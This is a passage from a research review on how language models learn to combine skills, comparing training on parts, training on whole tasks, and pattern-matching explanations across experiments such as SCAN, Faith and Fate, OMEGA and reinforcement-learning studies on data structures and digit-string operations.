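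Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, used invented biographies, which are closer to ordinary language. A model learned some facts in training and was given others in the prompt. In one example, the model has to give the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The prompt gives the editor's name, but the model has to recall from training who her partner is and what he does.

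Fine-tuning on the two kinds of question separately gave 35% on questions that mixed them, even when the sequence of relations (such as "business partner" followed by "occupation") was familiar. Fine-tuning directly on mixed questions gave 90% on familiar sequences, but only 18% when a question involved a relation that no training question had used. The model did best on such questions when it learned the two kinds separately and then trained on mixed ones with reinforcement learning. This supports Yuan and colleagues' two-stage method with more natural material. However, the separate questions were not very atomic, since each already required a chain of two to five facts, so the model only had left to learn how to combine remembered facts with facts from the prompt.

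Shin and colleagues' results with real programming commands count against the strongest form of the view. They taught a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, 119 single text-processing commands. They then trained it on sequences of two to four commands, each passing its output to the next, using solutions assembled from the model's own answers. The model extended what it had learned to sequences of five and six commands. But they had kept 30 commands out of the training sequences while still training the model on them singly. Averaged over sequences of two to six commands, accuracy was 88% when every command had appeared in training sequences, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had.

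The model combined those 30 commands nearly half the time, so it had learned more than a list of familiar sequences. But much of its ability depended on having practised the particular commands in combination, since a fully general skill would have carried over with little loss. Shin and colleagues used supervised training here, and reinforcement learning might have produced a more general skill. On Yuan and colleagues' string tasks, a model trained with reinforcement learning reached 64% for pairs of functions it had never practised in combination.

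## The case that models match familiar patterns instead of combining skills

The third view holds that models match problems to familiar patterns. If so, practice on parts, or even on combinations of them, should help mainly with problems similar to those practised. A model should do badly on unfamiliar problems even if it can do every step.

The idea is older than language models. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were poor models of the mind because they lacked systematicity. Someone who thinks systematically and understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" also understands "jump twice", because "twice" means the same thing after any verb.

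Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested this with SCAN, in which a network translates 20,910 simple commands into actions. In "jump opposite left and walk thrice", "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, so the correct output is LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. They used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and predate the transformers behind today's language models.

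After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. Lake and Baroni then removed every training command that contained "jump", except the single word itself. The networks still saw "run twice" and "walk twice", but the best one translated only 1.2% of commands such as "jump twice" correctly. When they repeated the experiment with "turn left", the score was 90.3%. The networks had seen the LTURN action next to other actions, because it also occurs in the translation of "walk left", but they had only seen JUMP by itself. The network represented "run" much like "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" resembled neither.

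With eight different commands combining "jump" with other words added to the training data, the best network got 38.3% of the other "jump" commands right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A learner that had grasped the rule would not need 32 examples, but memorisation alone would not explain the improvement on new commands.

Researchers disagreed about how much the "jump" test proves. Lake and Baroni themselves note that a one-word command gives a network little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. In a follow-up described in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), which rearranged familiar words into new phrases such as "jump around right", networks succeeded more often but still showed no sign of having learned the rules. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq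 model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports that changing the network's design also helped a good deal, so at least part of the failure came from the particular networks Lake and Baroni used.

### Matching fragments of a calculation

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) applied the argument to large language models in *Faith and Fate*. They describe a task as a computation graph, a dependency graph that also records the value at each node. For 7 × 49, the nodes include 7 × 9 = 63, the carried 6, 7 × 4 = 28, the sum 28 + 6 = 34 and the answer 343. They hypothesise that a model recognises fragments of such graphs from its training data and reproduces the results without having learned the procedure.

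GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell towards zero on longer numbers. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but did badly on larger ones. Training it on written-out steps gave the same result.

Researchers looked for matching by taking each step of a calculation, together with everything leading up to it, and counting how often that piece occurred in the training data. Pieces from correctly answered questions occurred much more often than those from wrongly answered ones. This is only a correlation, and common pieces may also be easier, for example because they involve fewer carries. Better evidence comes from products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size missing from the training data. For 82.3% of the model's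 correct answers, its working contained at least one error, so it probably did not get those answers from the working.

Dziri and colleagues also found that most errors were "propagation errors", in which the model performs a step correctly on wrong inputs. They conclude that models can perform single steps but fail to combine them. However, a model that combined steps perfectly but made one early mistake would show the same pattern, because every later step that used the wrong number would count as a propagation error.

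Their theoretical argument is about how errors build up. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε and a wrong result becomes right again with probability at most c. On very long chains, the success rate then cannot stay above

c ÷ (c + ε)

With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 9%. Dziri and colleagues assume that recovery is rare because it would happen only by luck. For a model that checks its work and recovers 9% of the time, the limit would be 90%. The argument also applies to anything that makes mistakes, so it gives no particular reason to think that models match patterns.

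Later results weaken the claim that transformers cannot solve problems larger than those they trained on. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, and it failed on puzzles larger than those in its training data. In *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on small puzzles of this kind. Its accuracy on puzzles one level harder rose by 53 percentage points. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reached 85% on the trained sizes and 82% on the harder level.

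Accumulated errors also explain only some of the later failures. Sun and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to questions about the rank of a matrix (the number of linearly independent rows). As the matrices grew, the share of the reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% to below 40%, and guesses about the answer replaced it. The remaining calculations became more accurate.

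### Skills trained apart and tested together

*OMEGA*'s main evidence for the third view comes from training two skills separately and testing them together. The problems in *OMEGA* come from 40 templates, programs that each generate one type of problem. For each pair of skills, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 500 problems per skill, none of which needed both skills. The model then often scored above 69% on problems that needed one skill, but on problems that needed both, it typically gained about 6 percentage points or nothing.

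Sun and colleagues suspect that the training fits the model to patterns within each skill. But the model had not always learned both skills well. In one pair of skills, it reached over 80% on problems about rotating polygons but only 22% on problems about patterns of letters.

Two pairs of skills did better, with gains of 7.5 and 15 points on the combined problems. When Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in a pair with a related one, the gain shrank or disappeared. When they replaced both, the model scored 18 points lower than before training for one pair and 3 points lower for the other. They conclude that reinforcement learning can help a model combine skills that fit together well. The evidence for this is thin, because each combined test had only 20 to 50 problems, so a gain of 7.5 points is fewer than four problems. The researchers also chose these two pairs because they had already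 shown gains.

Problems that require a change of strategy give clearer evidence of pattern matching. Finding the rank of an ordinary matrix takes a long series of row operations, but a checkerboard of ones and zeros has only two different rows, so its rank is 2 however large it is. Before training, the model solved 70% of the rank problems that call for this kind of insight. Training on ordinary matrices raised its score on ordinary matrices by 56 points but lowered its score on the insight problems by 30. The training seems to have made the model rely more on the familiar method, although this test was also small.

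Yuan and colleagues reply that *OMEGA*'s training never rewarded the model for combining skills, an explanation that fits their own results with string functions. A similar practical conclusion comes from He and colleagues, who recommend that developers favour checkable multi-step tasks over isolated drills.

The reply is plausible, but a missing reward cannot be the whole explanation. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a container. They trained it on six features separately, such as gravity and a moving container. It then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none before training, although no combination had earned a reward.

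Sun, Cao and colleagues attribute the difference from *OMEGA* to the structure of the tasks. A program can handle gravity in one module and the moving container in another, so the model only has to merge the two, whereas in *OMEGA* it has to find a new line of reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because the follow-up also used a newer model, six skills instead of two, and 6,000 training problems instead of 1,000.

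There is also evidence that rewarding models for combining skills does not always teach them to do it. *Select and Improve* reports that reinforcement learning on chains of algebra problems failed unless the model had already seen some chains, and describes this result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues.

*OMEGA*'s combined problems are also a different kind of test from nested string functions. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that a model cannot solve by applying one skill after the other. One of them asks for the greatest common divisor of

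x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4

The two polynomials factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so their greatest common divisor is x² + 1. An obvious way to combine the two practised skills (finding greatest common divisors of whole numbers and finding roots of polynomials) is to look for real roots that the polynomials share. The only real root of the first is 1, and those of the second are 2 and −2, so this method misses the common factor, which has no real roots.

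To solve this, the model has to work out that it should compare factors, or that the method for whole numbers also works for polynomials. Nested string problems require no such insight. A low score on *OMEGA* may therefore mean that the model failed to find the idea that connects two skills, and rewarding it for solving simpler combinations might not fix that. A fair test of Yuan and colleagues' reply would be to train a model on some of *OMEGA*'s combined problems, then test it on pairs of skills it had never practised together.

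### What counts as a pattern

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines "pattern matching" precisely enough to predict where it will work. Critics often use the term loosely, applying it after a model has failed.

Suppose a learner sees that (2 + 3) × 4 and (1 + 4) × 4 both give 20. It can guess that "2 + 3" and "1 + 4" are interchangeable. If it has also seen that (2 + 3) × 6 is 30, it can infer that (1 + 4) × 6 is 30 without knowing how to add or multiply. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if the data show both in at least k shared contexts and they give the same answer in every context they share. Pattern matching is generalisation within the training set's k-coverage, which is everything a learner can reach from the training examples by swapping such fragments.

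To test this, they trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on an artificial task with 50 symbols. One random table turned the first two symbols of a problem into an intermediate result, and a second table combined that result with a third symbol to give the answer. Random tables lack the regularities of arithmetic, so the models had little to rely on except swaps. In the main test problems, each table entry had appeared in training, but the combination of entries was new.

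Coverage was necessary but not sufficient. With 5,000 training examples, at least one shared context already supported the swaps needed for every test problem. But the models learned much faster and more reliably when many contexts supported a swap. They needed about 20,000 examples, roughly a third of the 61,000 possible combinations, to solve nearly all the test problems. On problems outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at the 2% expected from guessing.

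Chang and colleagues also proved how much data a learner of this kind needs. If there are n symbols, the number of training examples has to grow roughly in proportion to

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

The exponent lies between 2 and 2.5, and the measured value was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data required by almost five. For a task with three steps, the measured exponent was 2.58, so doubling the number of symbols requires almost six times as much data. Increasing the model from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters left the exponents about the same.

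Pattern matching works especially poorly when a task uses the same input twice. In (a + b) × c, "2 + 3" and "1 + 4" are interchangeable because both equal 5, but in (a + b) × b the first gives 15 and the second gives 20. A learner can then swap two fragments only if they also have the same b, so it has to learn each value of b separately. On an artificial task with this structure, the models failed even with 50,000 of the 61,000 combinations in training. Much longer training raised accuracy to 96%, but the models still had no single internal representation of the intermediate result.

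Writing out that result reduced the data required but did not fully solve the problem. Many planning tasks use the same information at several points, and Chang and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason language models do poorly on them.

Under this definition, a model that matches patterns can still solve combinations it has never seen. Solving new combinations is therefore evidence against the third view only if they fall outside the coverage of the training data. Chang and colleagues describe two other ways to generalise that could work in such cases. A model could use a general property of an operation, such as a + b = b + a, or reuse one operation at different positions in a problem.

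The second of these may have happened in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Their model nested functions that it had only practised one at a time, so it had seen no nested examples from which to learn swaps for those functions. The definition fits this case only loosely, because it covers fixed-length problems with one-symbol answers, while their model wrote out its reasoning.

Results from Countdown also count against a strict version of the view. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models trained with reinforcement learning could solve problems whose solution trees had shapes absent from the training data. But a new shape can still consist of familiar smaller trees, and some shapes remained much harder than others of the same depth.

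### What success in research mathematics shows

By 2026, AI systems were solving research-level problems in mathematics. A new proof may combine dozens of known results in a way nobody has written down before, and each step has to fit the ones it depends on. It is no longer reasonable to claim that language models are generally unable to combine skills. Dziri and colleagues tested particular models from 2023, and those models' failure to multiply larger numbers is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

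A supporter of the third view could answer that the training data of these systems is so broad that it covers even a new proof. This is hard to rule out, because Chang and colleagues could calculate coverage for problems made from 50 symbols, but nobody can do the same for a large part of the web. However, if supporters explain every success by some unknown similarity to the training data, they cannot use the view to predict which problems a model will fail to solve.

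The mathematical results do not show that training on parts produced the ability either. Large models learn from complete proofs and programs during pretraining, and developers also reward them for solving whole problems. Either of these could also have taught a model to combine results, and researchers cannot tell from a finished proof which kind of training did. To find out, they have to train copies of the same model that differ only in whether they practise the parts or the combinations.

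## Training on parts against training on combinations, compared directly

Suppose two copies of a model are trained with the same algorithm for the same number of steps, one on parts and the other on combinations, and both are then tested on the whole task. The three views imply different results. If mastering the parts is enough, both copies should do about equally well. If combining is a separate skill, the copy trained on parts should fall short even when it performs each part well. If models match patterns, each copy should improve mainly on problems like those it practised. He et al. ran this experiment with data structures.

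### Single operations against sequences

The tasks cover arrays, binary search trees, heaps, hashmaps and Bloom filters. A heap is a tree that keeps its smallest number on top, a hashmap sorts items into numbered buckets, and a Bloom filter keeps a rough record of a set in a row of counters. A part is one operation on one of these structures, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the array 1, 2, 3, which gives 1, 2, 4, 3 because positions count from 0. A whole is a sequence of operations. After that insertion, the model might have to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which leaves 2, 5, 4, 3.

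He et al. trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences of operations. They trained each copy for 30 steps with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30. Length is the number of items in the starting structure and, for sequences, also the number of operations.

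At Level I, where every operation is an insertion, the copy trained on single insertions improved at those but only marginally at sequences, while the copy trained on sequences improved at both. At Level II, which mixes insertions with deletions, the copy trained on single operations improved little or not at all at sequences. The copy trained on sequences clearly improved at them and was about as good at single operations as the other copy. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern at Level II.

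He and colleagues also grouped the Level II problems by how often they switch between inserting and deleting ("insert, insert, delete, insert" has two switches). The copy trained on single operations stayed close to the original model regardless of the number of switches.

At Level III, the model builds segment trees using four skills: splitting an interval, summarising one number, merging two summaries and packaging the result as a node. The original model was already nearly perfect at each skill separately. Training it on the separate skills barely improved its performance on whole trees, and its score soon fell almost to zero as the trees grew. Training it on whole trees helped much more, although the score also dropped sharply on larger trees.

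This is weaker evidence than it looks that mastering the parts is not enough, because a segment tree needs many parts. Each of the n numbers takes two skill uses and each of the n − 1 merges takes three, for a total of 5n − 3, so a tree over 30 numbers needs 147. The product baseline for that tree is 23% if each use succeeds 99% of the time, and 5% at 98%. Much of the decline could therefore happen without any special difficulty in joining the parts. The model could also learn little from practising the separate skills, because at 99% accuracy about 95% of GRPO's groups of five attempts are all correct and so give no learning signal.

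The amount of practice differed at the other levels too. With 128 problems per step, each copy worked through 3,840 problems, but the copy trained on single operations practised 3,840 operations while the copy trained on sequences practised between 19,200 and 38,400. This imbalance makes it harder to tell whether the model learned to combine operations or just had more practice at them, though a developer with a fixed number of training steps may not care why sequences work better.

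The Level II results count somewhat against the second explanation, because the two copies were about equally good at single operations. They don't rule it out, since small differences per operation add up over a long sequence. He et al. scored only the final structure, so the results don't show whether a failed sequence went wrong within an operation or in moving from one operation to the next.

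### Imitation, transfer back to the parts and unfamiliar skills

He and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mixed sequences. For the fine-tuning, they wrote template solutions that gave the structure after every operation. The fine-tuned model did well at the lengths it had trained on but much worse on longer problems, where reinforcement learning held up better. The two runs differed in more than the algorithm, since fine-tuning ran for 300 steps of 32 examples and taught the model to imitate a template, while reinforcement learning ran for 30 steps and let the model work in its own way.

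Other experiments found that training on combinations improves performance on the parts. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, models trained only on combinations of three string functions could apply each function on its own. Reinforcement learning on these combinations raised accuracy on single functions by 43.7% over supervised fine-tuning alone, and matched the result of training on single functions directly.

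Cheng and colleagues found an exception when they used supervised fine-tuning on questions about invented biographies. Models trained on mixed questions scored 76% on new sequences of familiar relations, against 28% for models trained on the two kinds of question separately. But when a question involved a relation absent from all the training questions, separate training did slightly better, with 24% against 18%. Separate training used about 91,000 examples, half as many as mixed training.

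He and colleagues likewise found that practice with combinations helped little when a task needed a new skill. After practising ordinary search trees, the model improved only slightly at building k-d trees, which store points with several coordinates and require splitting the points along one coordinate. Training directly on k-d trees helped far more. Gains were also modest when the researchers presented the search-tree task as a story about patients booking clinic appointments, which the model first had to translate into a tree problem.

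In a pilot study, He et al. used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model turns a user's request into calls to software functions. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 requests that needed one call, and another on 300 that needed several. The copy trained on single calls did poorly on requests that needed several, while the other did well on both kinds.

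This is weak evidence about combining skills, because no call uses another's result. A typical request is for the weather in several cities. The copy trained on single calls may simply have learned to stop after one, much as Yuan and colleagues' model ignored nesting after being trained on single functions.

### A bound on failure

He and colleagues explain the difference between the two directions of transfer with a bound on how often a model fails at a whole. The bound concerns the situations a model meets, where a situation is a skill together with its input, such as inserting 6 into a tree that holds 5 and 8. Let q(c) be the share of the training on parts that consists of situation c, and e(c) the model's error rate in that situation. The average error on parts is

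ε = sum over all c of q(c) × e(c)

Next, let v(c) be how often situation c is expected to arise in a whole of T steps, counting each step as if the model had made no mistake before it. The whole can fail only if the model makes a first mistake at some step. The chance of this is at most the sum of the chances at each step:

chance of failure ≤ sum over all c of v(c) × e(c)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(c) gives

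chance of failure ≤ sum over all c of [v(c) ÷ q(c)] × q(c) × e(c)

The coverage factor C is the largest value of v(c) ÷ q(c). Putting C in place of every ratio can only make the sum larger, so

chance of failure ≤ C × ε

The values of v(c) add up to T and those of q(c) add up to 1, so C is never smaller than T. It equals T when the training on parts contains each situation in the same proportion as the wholes do. In that case, a model with a 1% error rate on parts fails on at most 20% of wholes with 20 steps, or about 18% if the errors are independent.

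Poorer coverage weakens the guarantee. Suppose 6 of the 20 steps work on a structure that a deletion has just rearranged, but such cases make up only 10% of the training on parts. The coverage factor is then 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60, and the bound rises to 60%. In the worst case, a model that scores 99% on the parts makes all its errors on these cases. Its error rate on them is then 10%, and six such steps add up to 60%.

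He and colleagues prove that any bound must depend on the number of steps. For example, a model that must insert the numbers 1 to 20 into an empty list, and gets only the last insertion wrong, would have a 5% error rate on the parts but fail the whole task every time. The product baseline would predict a 36% success rate.

A high bound means only that failure is possible. Shin and colleagues show that poor coverage can matter a great deal or hardly at all. They trained small models to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. To make training answers, they joined two shorter strings and kept the longer of their two runs. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but this method gives four. Filtering out these wrong answers left the models with no correct examples of longer runs formed across the join. When such a run was three symbols longer than any run in either half,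 accuracy was close to zero.

On addition problems, by contrast, the model could still solve sums with a carry between blocks after filtering had removed every such sum from its training data. Shin and colleagues suggest that it generalised from the carries within blocks that remained in the data.

The bound also assumes that a model is equally likely to make a mistake in a given situation whether it occurs alone or within a longer problem. This leaves out the difficulty that supporters of the second view consider most important. For chains, the theory is therefore quite favourable to the first view, because a model with a low enough error rate on a suitable mix of parts must succeed on most wholes. The theory also explains how training on parts could fail even if combining were not a separate skill.

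Branching is different because a model that has split an array in half can work on either half next. A single-part problem never offers such a choice, so q(c) is zero for these situations and the bound gives no guarantee, even for a model that makes no mistakes on the parts. Merging two summaries can be a separate exercise, but the training may rarely include the kinds of summaries that arise in large trees. Qu also found that models can be reliable at individual skills and still struggle to choose between them. In the segment-tree task, though, a simple rule such as "always finish the left half first" would settle the choice, so keeping track of distant results may be harder than choosing.

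Transfer from whole to part is easier because the first step of a whole is a part. If a mistake at that step always ruins the final answer, a model that fails 10% of wholes gets at most 10% of first steps wrong, however long the wholes are. This limit carries over to a separate test of parts only if the test contains similar situations. For example, accuracy on first insertions into an empty tree doesn't measure accuracy on insertions into a large one. The sequences used by He and colleagues started from structures that already held several items, so their first operations resembled the single-operation problems. The argument is weaker for a model that notices and repairs its mistakes.

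### Why the coding results look different

Coding agents seem to contradict these findings, since Xie and colleagues' 7B model repaired more faults after practising finding functions than after training on a similar number of complete repairs. But the difference was only 11 faults out of 500, which could be chance. Their other three part-tasks all did worse than complete repairs when they used 500 examples of each:

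| Training of the 7B model | Faults repaired (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| 491 complete repairs | 10.6 |
| 500 examples of finding functions | 12.8 |
| 500 examples of locating reported faults | 9.6 |
| 500 examples of rewriting functions | 7.8 |
| 500 examples of finding what a function calls | 6.4 |

Better data may explain part of the advantage of training on finding functions. The complete repairs came from 11 software projects, while the full function-finding set covered 226. Xie and colleagues found that examples from more projects worked better even when the number of examples stayed the same. The complete repairs also came from older models, because they were taken from the 2024 SWE-Gym dataset.

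Model size is a poor explanation for the disagreement, because this 7B model is within the 4B to 8B range that He and colleagues tested. Larger models may need less practice at combining, but even the 30B model in Xu and colleagues' experiments gained a good deal from practice on linked pairs.

Earlier exposure to whole tasks probably explains part of the difference. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which controls the data used at each training stage, reports that reinforcement learning carries over to new contexts only if pretraining included at least a little material from those contexts. *Select and Improve* supports this, since its models also needed exposure to some chains first. A coding model already exposed to many complete repairs may need practice only on the part of the task it does worst.

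Yang and colleagues' results with Kimi-Dev fit this explanation. When they ran their models as agents without any agent training, the version trained with reinforcement learning to write fixes and tests did worse than the version without reinforcement learning. They suggest it had become too used to the format of the fixed workflow. After some training on complete agent sessions, the version with reinforcement learning usually did as well or better. Practice on parts therefore seems to have helped mainly once the model had also learned to use them in the whole task. But pretraining cannot be the full explanation, because the models He and colleagues used had also seen plenty of code.

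The size of the parts probably matters more. Finding a function took an average of 29 steps, which is already a long combination of skills by He and colleagues' standards. Xie and colleagues also tried a much smaller task, renaming a function with a single edit, and it transferred less well than finding functions did.

The coding model also had more to gain from training on this part. Before training, the 7B model put its changes in the right file only 4.4% of the time. Training on finding functions raised this to 53.6%, slightly above the 48.2% reached by training on complete repairs. In the segment-tree task, the model was already nearly perfect at every part. This difference fits the first view, that training should target the weakest part, but it doesn't explain why better insertions improved results on Level I sequences so little.

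A decisive experiment would train one copy of a model on sequences and another on the same operations posed one at a time, with the correct structure given before each. Both copies would practise the same skills on the same inputs, in the same amounts. If they did equally well on new sequences, coverage and the amount of practice would explain He and colleagues' results. If the copy trained on separate operations still did worse, joining the operations must teach something that practising them separately does not. A third copy could practise several unrelated operations in each problem, to check whether longer problems alone produce the benefit.

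For coding agents, researchers could split recorded repairs into searching, planning and editing steps, then train one model on the separate steps and another on the complete repairs. Both training sets would then come from the same projects and the same teacher model. To find out whether the result depends on having seen complete repairs in pretraining, they would need to repeat the experiment on models pretrained with and without them.

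## Whether the model must already solve the whole problem sometimes

Reinforcement learning from final answers can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes. When every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO gets no useful signal from it. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition mathematics problems, and most such problems gave no useful signal at any point in training.

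A model is least likely to solve the whole problem when the task is long. If it gets each step right 60% of the time, independently, it solves a four-step problem in about 13% of attempts but a twenty-step problem in only about one in 27,000. If practice on shorter problems raised the rate per step to 90%, the model would solve the twenty-step problem 12% of the time, and ordinary reinforcement learning could improve it from there.

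*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that hard problems often stay unsolved for many training steps and then abruptly become solvable. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives the same pattern mathematically for training on problems of mixed lengths. The model masters the short problems first. Its reward on the next length stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly once correct solutions are frequent enough to affect training.

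All this assumes that better parts eventually produce some correct wholes. Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning can do when they don't.

### The dispute over amplification

If a model learns only from its own successes, training may merely raise the frequency of solutions it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this happens in practice. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

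Both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 2% of its attempts. Training raises the success rate to 80% on seven of them and lowers it to zero on the other three. The average success rate rises from 2% to 56%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts falls from over 99% to 70%.

The base models' late successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a base model had solved 25 problems on which its accuracy was below 5%, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. On the 2024 AIME, this was true for 5 out of 6 problems, leaving aside one unclear case. The base models could also already have produced the trained models' solutions. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend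 the range of problems a model could solve.

These results show that reinforcement learning often reduces the number of problems a model can solve, but that number can fall even when the model learns to solve new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times. Meanwhile, the model lost the ability to solve others, including some it had only just learned to solve. The mathematics models in Yue and colleagues' main comparison had trained on GSM8K and MATH, two standard problem sets that were not designed to reward new combinations of skills.

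Whether a model "already has" a solution also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Yue and colleagues themselves point out that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain a correct solution. Only success within a feasible number of attempts can affect training.

### Two operations on five digits

Qu argues that the dispute has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can do beforehand. *Primitives and Paths* distinguishes three situations:

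- **Amplification:** the model performs the parts reliably and sometimes solves the whole, so training can make its successes more frequent.
- **Composition-limited:** the model performs the parts reliably but almost never solves the whole.
- **Acquisition-limited:** the model rarely solves the whole and lacks at least one of the parts, which it probably has to learn from examples first.

A model might also solve the full problem while failing tests of the sub-problems. Qu takes this as a sign that the researcher has chosen the wrong sub-problems or tested them badly.

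The experiment uses two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so 8 becomes 1. Starting from 41729, F followed by G gives 17294 and then 47294, whereas G followed by F gives 71729 and then 17297. Every problem takes two to four operations and includes both F and G. A program checks each intermediate string, and the model earns a reward only if all of them are right, so it can't earn one by guessing the final answer.

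Qu gave copies of three small models different supervised training. Some copies learned only F, and others learned F and G separately. Some copies from each group were then trained on 100 or 300 examples of composed problems. All copies then went through the same 150 updates of reinforcement learning, three times over. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new composed problems.

| Supervised training | Accuracy on G alone (%) | pass@1 before (%) | pass@1 after (%) | pass@64 before (%) | pass@64 after (%) |
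|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F, then 100 composed examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F, then 300 composed examples | 0 | 0.3 | 17.2 | 3.3 | 37.6 |
| F and G | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F and G, then 100 composed examples | 100 | 6.4 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| F and G, then 300 composed examples | 100 | 75.1 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 100 |

The copy that had mastered both operations solved no composed problems in 9,600 attempts, and reinforcement learning did not change that. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct also stayed at zero with both skills perfect, but it reached 31% after 100 composed examples and 87% after 300. As with Yuan and colleagues' string functions, training on single operations may have taught the models to stop after one. Even so, a developer who had tested only the parts would have expected the models to solve nearly every composed problem.

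Separate practice did, however, make the composed examples much more effective. After training on the same 300 composed examples, the copy that knew only F reached 0.3%, while the copy that knew both operations reached 75%.

Reinforcement learning also did more here than make common solutions more common, which would mainly have raised pass@1. In the copies that began with few successes, pass@64 rose a great deal too. The copy with 100 composed examples still fell well short of solving everything. After training, 64 attempts solved hardly more problems than one, so either the copy still couldn't solve some problems or some of the three runs went much better than others.

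One row doesn't fit well with the finding that training on whole problems transfers to their parts. The copy trained on G only inside composed problems learned to use it there, but almost never performed it correctly when asked for G alone. Testing G alone therefore missed something the model could do. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show whether testing the parts predicts the outcome better than counting successes on the whole problem.

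Gemma-3-1B was an exception. It had mastered both operations but seen no composed examples, and it too failed every test problem in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning still raised its pass@1 to 48%. Qu then checked the training problems and found that, before reinforcement learning began, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. If the test problems were equally hard, a set of 150 would contain no solvable problem about 64% of the time, so a success rate this low is easy to miss. A few early successes were apparently enough to get training started, since each one makes the same procedure more likely on the next problem.

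### Three experiments with different answers

*Select and Improve* used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and arithmetic modulo 11, where 7 + 5 gives 1. Scrambled labels stand for the numbers so that the model can't rely on ordinary arithmetic. Some problems ask for the result of several operations, and others give the result and ask for the starting number. In a composed problem, the answer to one part becomes a number in the next. For example, if 5 times x is 5, then x is 1, and the next part might ask which number gives 1 when x is added to it.

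Fine-tuning taught the model to solve separate problems of two to five steps. Reinforcement learning on longer compositions then helped only if fine-tuning had also included two-part compositions.

The failure without them was probably not caused by a complete absence of reward. With only 11 possible answers, a model that guesses is right 9% of the time, and a group of eight guesses contains at least one success 53% of the time. The model would have learned nothing from such rewards about passing a result from one part to the next. Guessing would also give a pass@64 of 99.8%, so pass@64 is almost no indication here of how often the model finds a correct solution.

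Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. Copies of the model that had learned only to work forwards solved 10.7% of the longer problems that ask for a starting number, little better than guessing. Reinforcement learning raised this to only 11.0%. Copies that had seen both forward and backward solutions improved from 47.0% to 95.7% across all the longer problems, mostly by learning which method suits which problem. Training also made known methods more reliable, but it did not teach the model a missing one.

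*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* reached a more optimistic conclusion with a small model trained from scratch on an artificial grammar. Each rule lets a single letter stand for a string. If `c` stands for `ae` and `a` stands for `bc`, the model can reduce `bae` to `bc` and then to `a`. It has to reduce a long string to a given letter and has 256 tokens to write out all the steps. Its pretraining contained only single-rule steps, and the harder problems need more of these than fit, so the model must find shortcuts such as going from `bae` directly to `a`.

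Reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve even the hardest problems, and the researchers could see how by checking every step against the grammar. Training first made single-rule steps more reliable. Valid shortcuts that merge several steps began to spread after about 5,000 updates and were more common than single-rule steps by about update 12,500.

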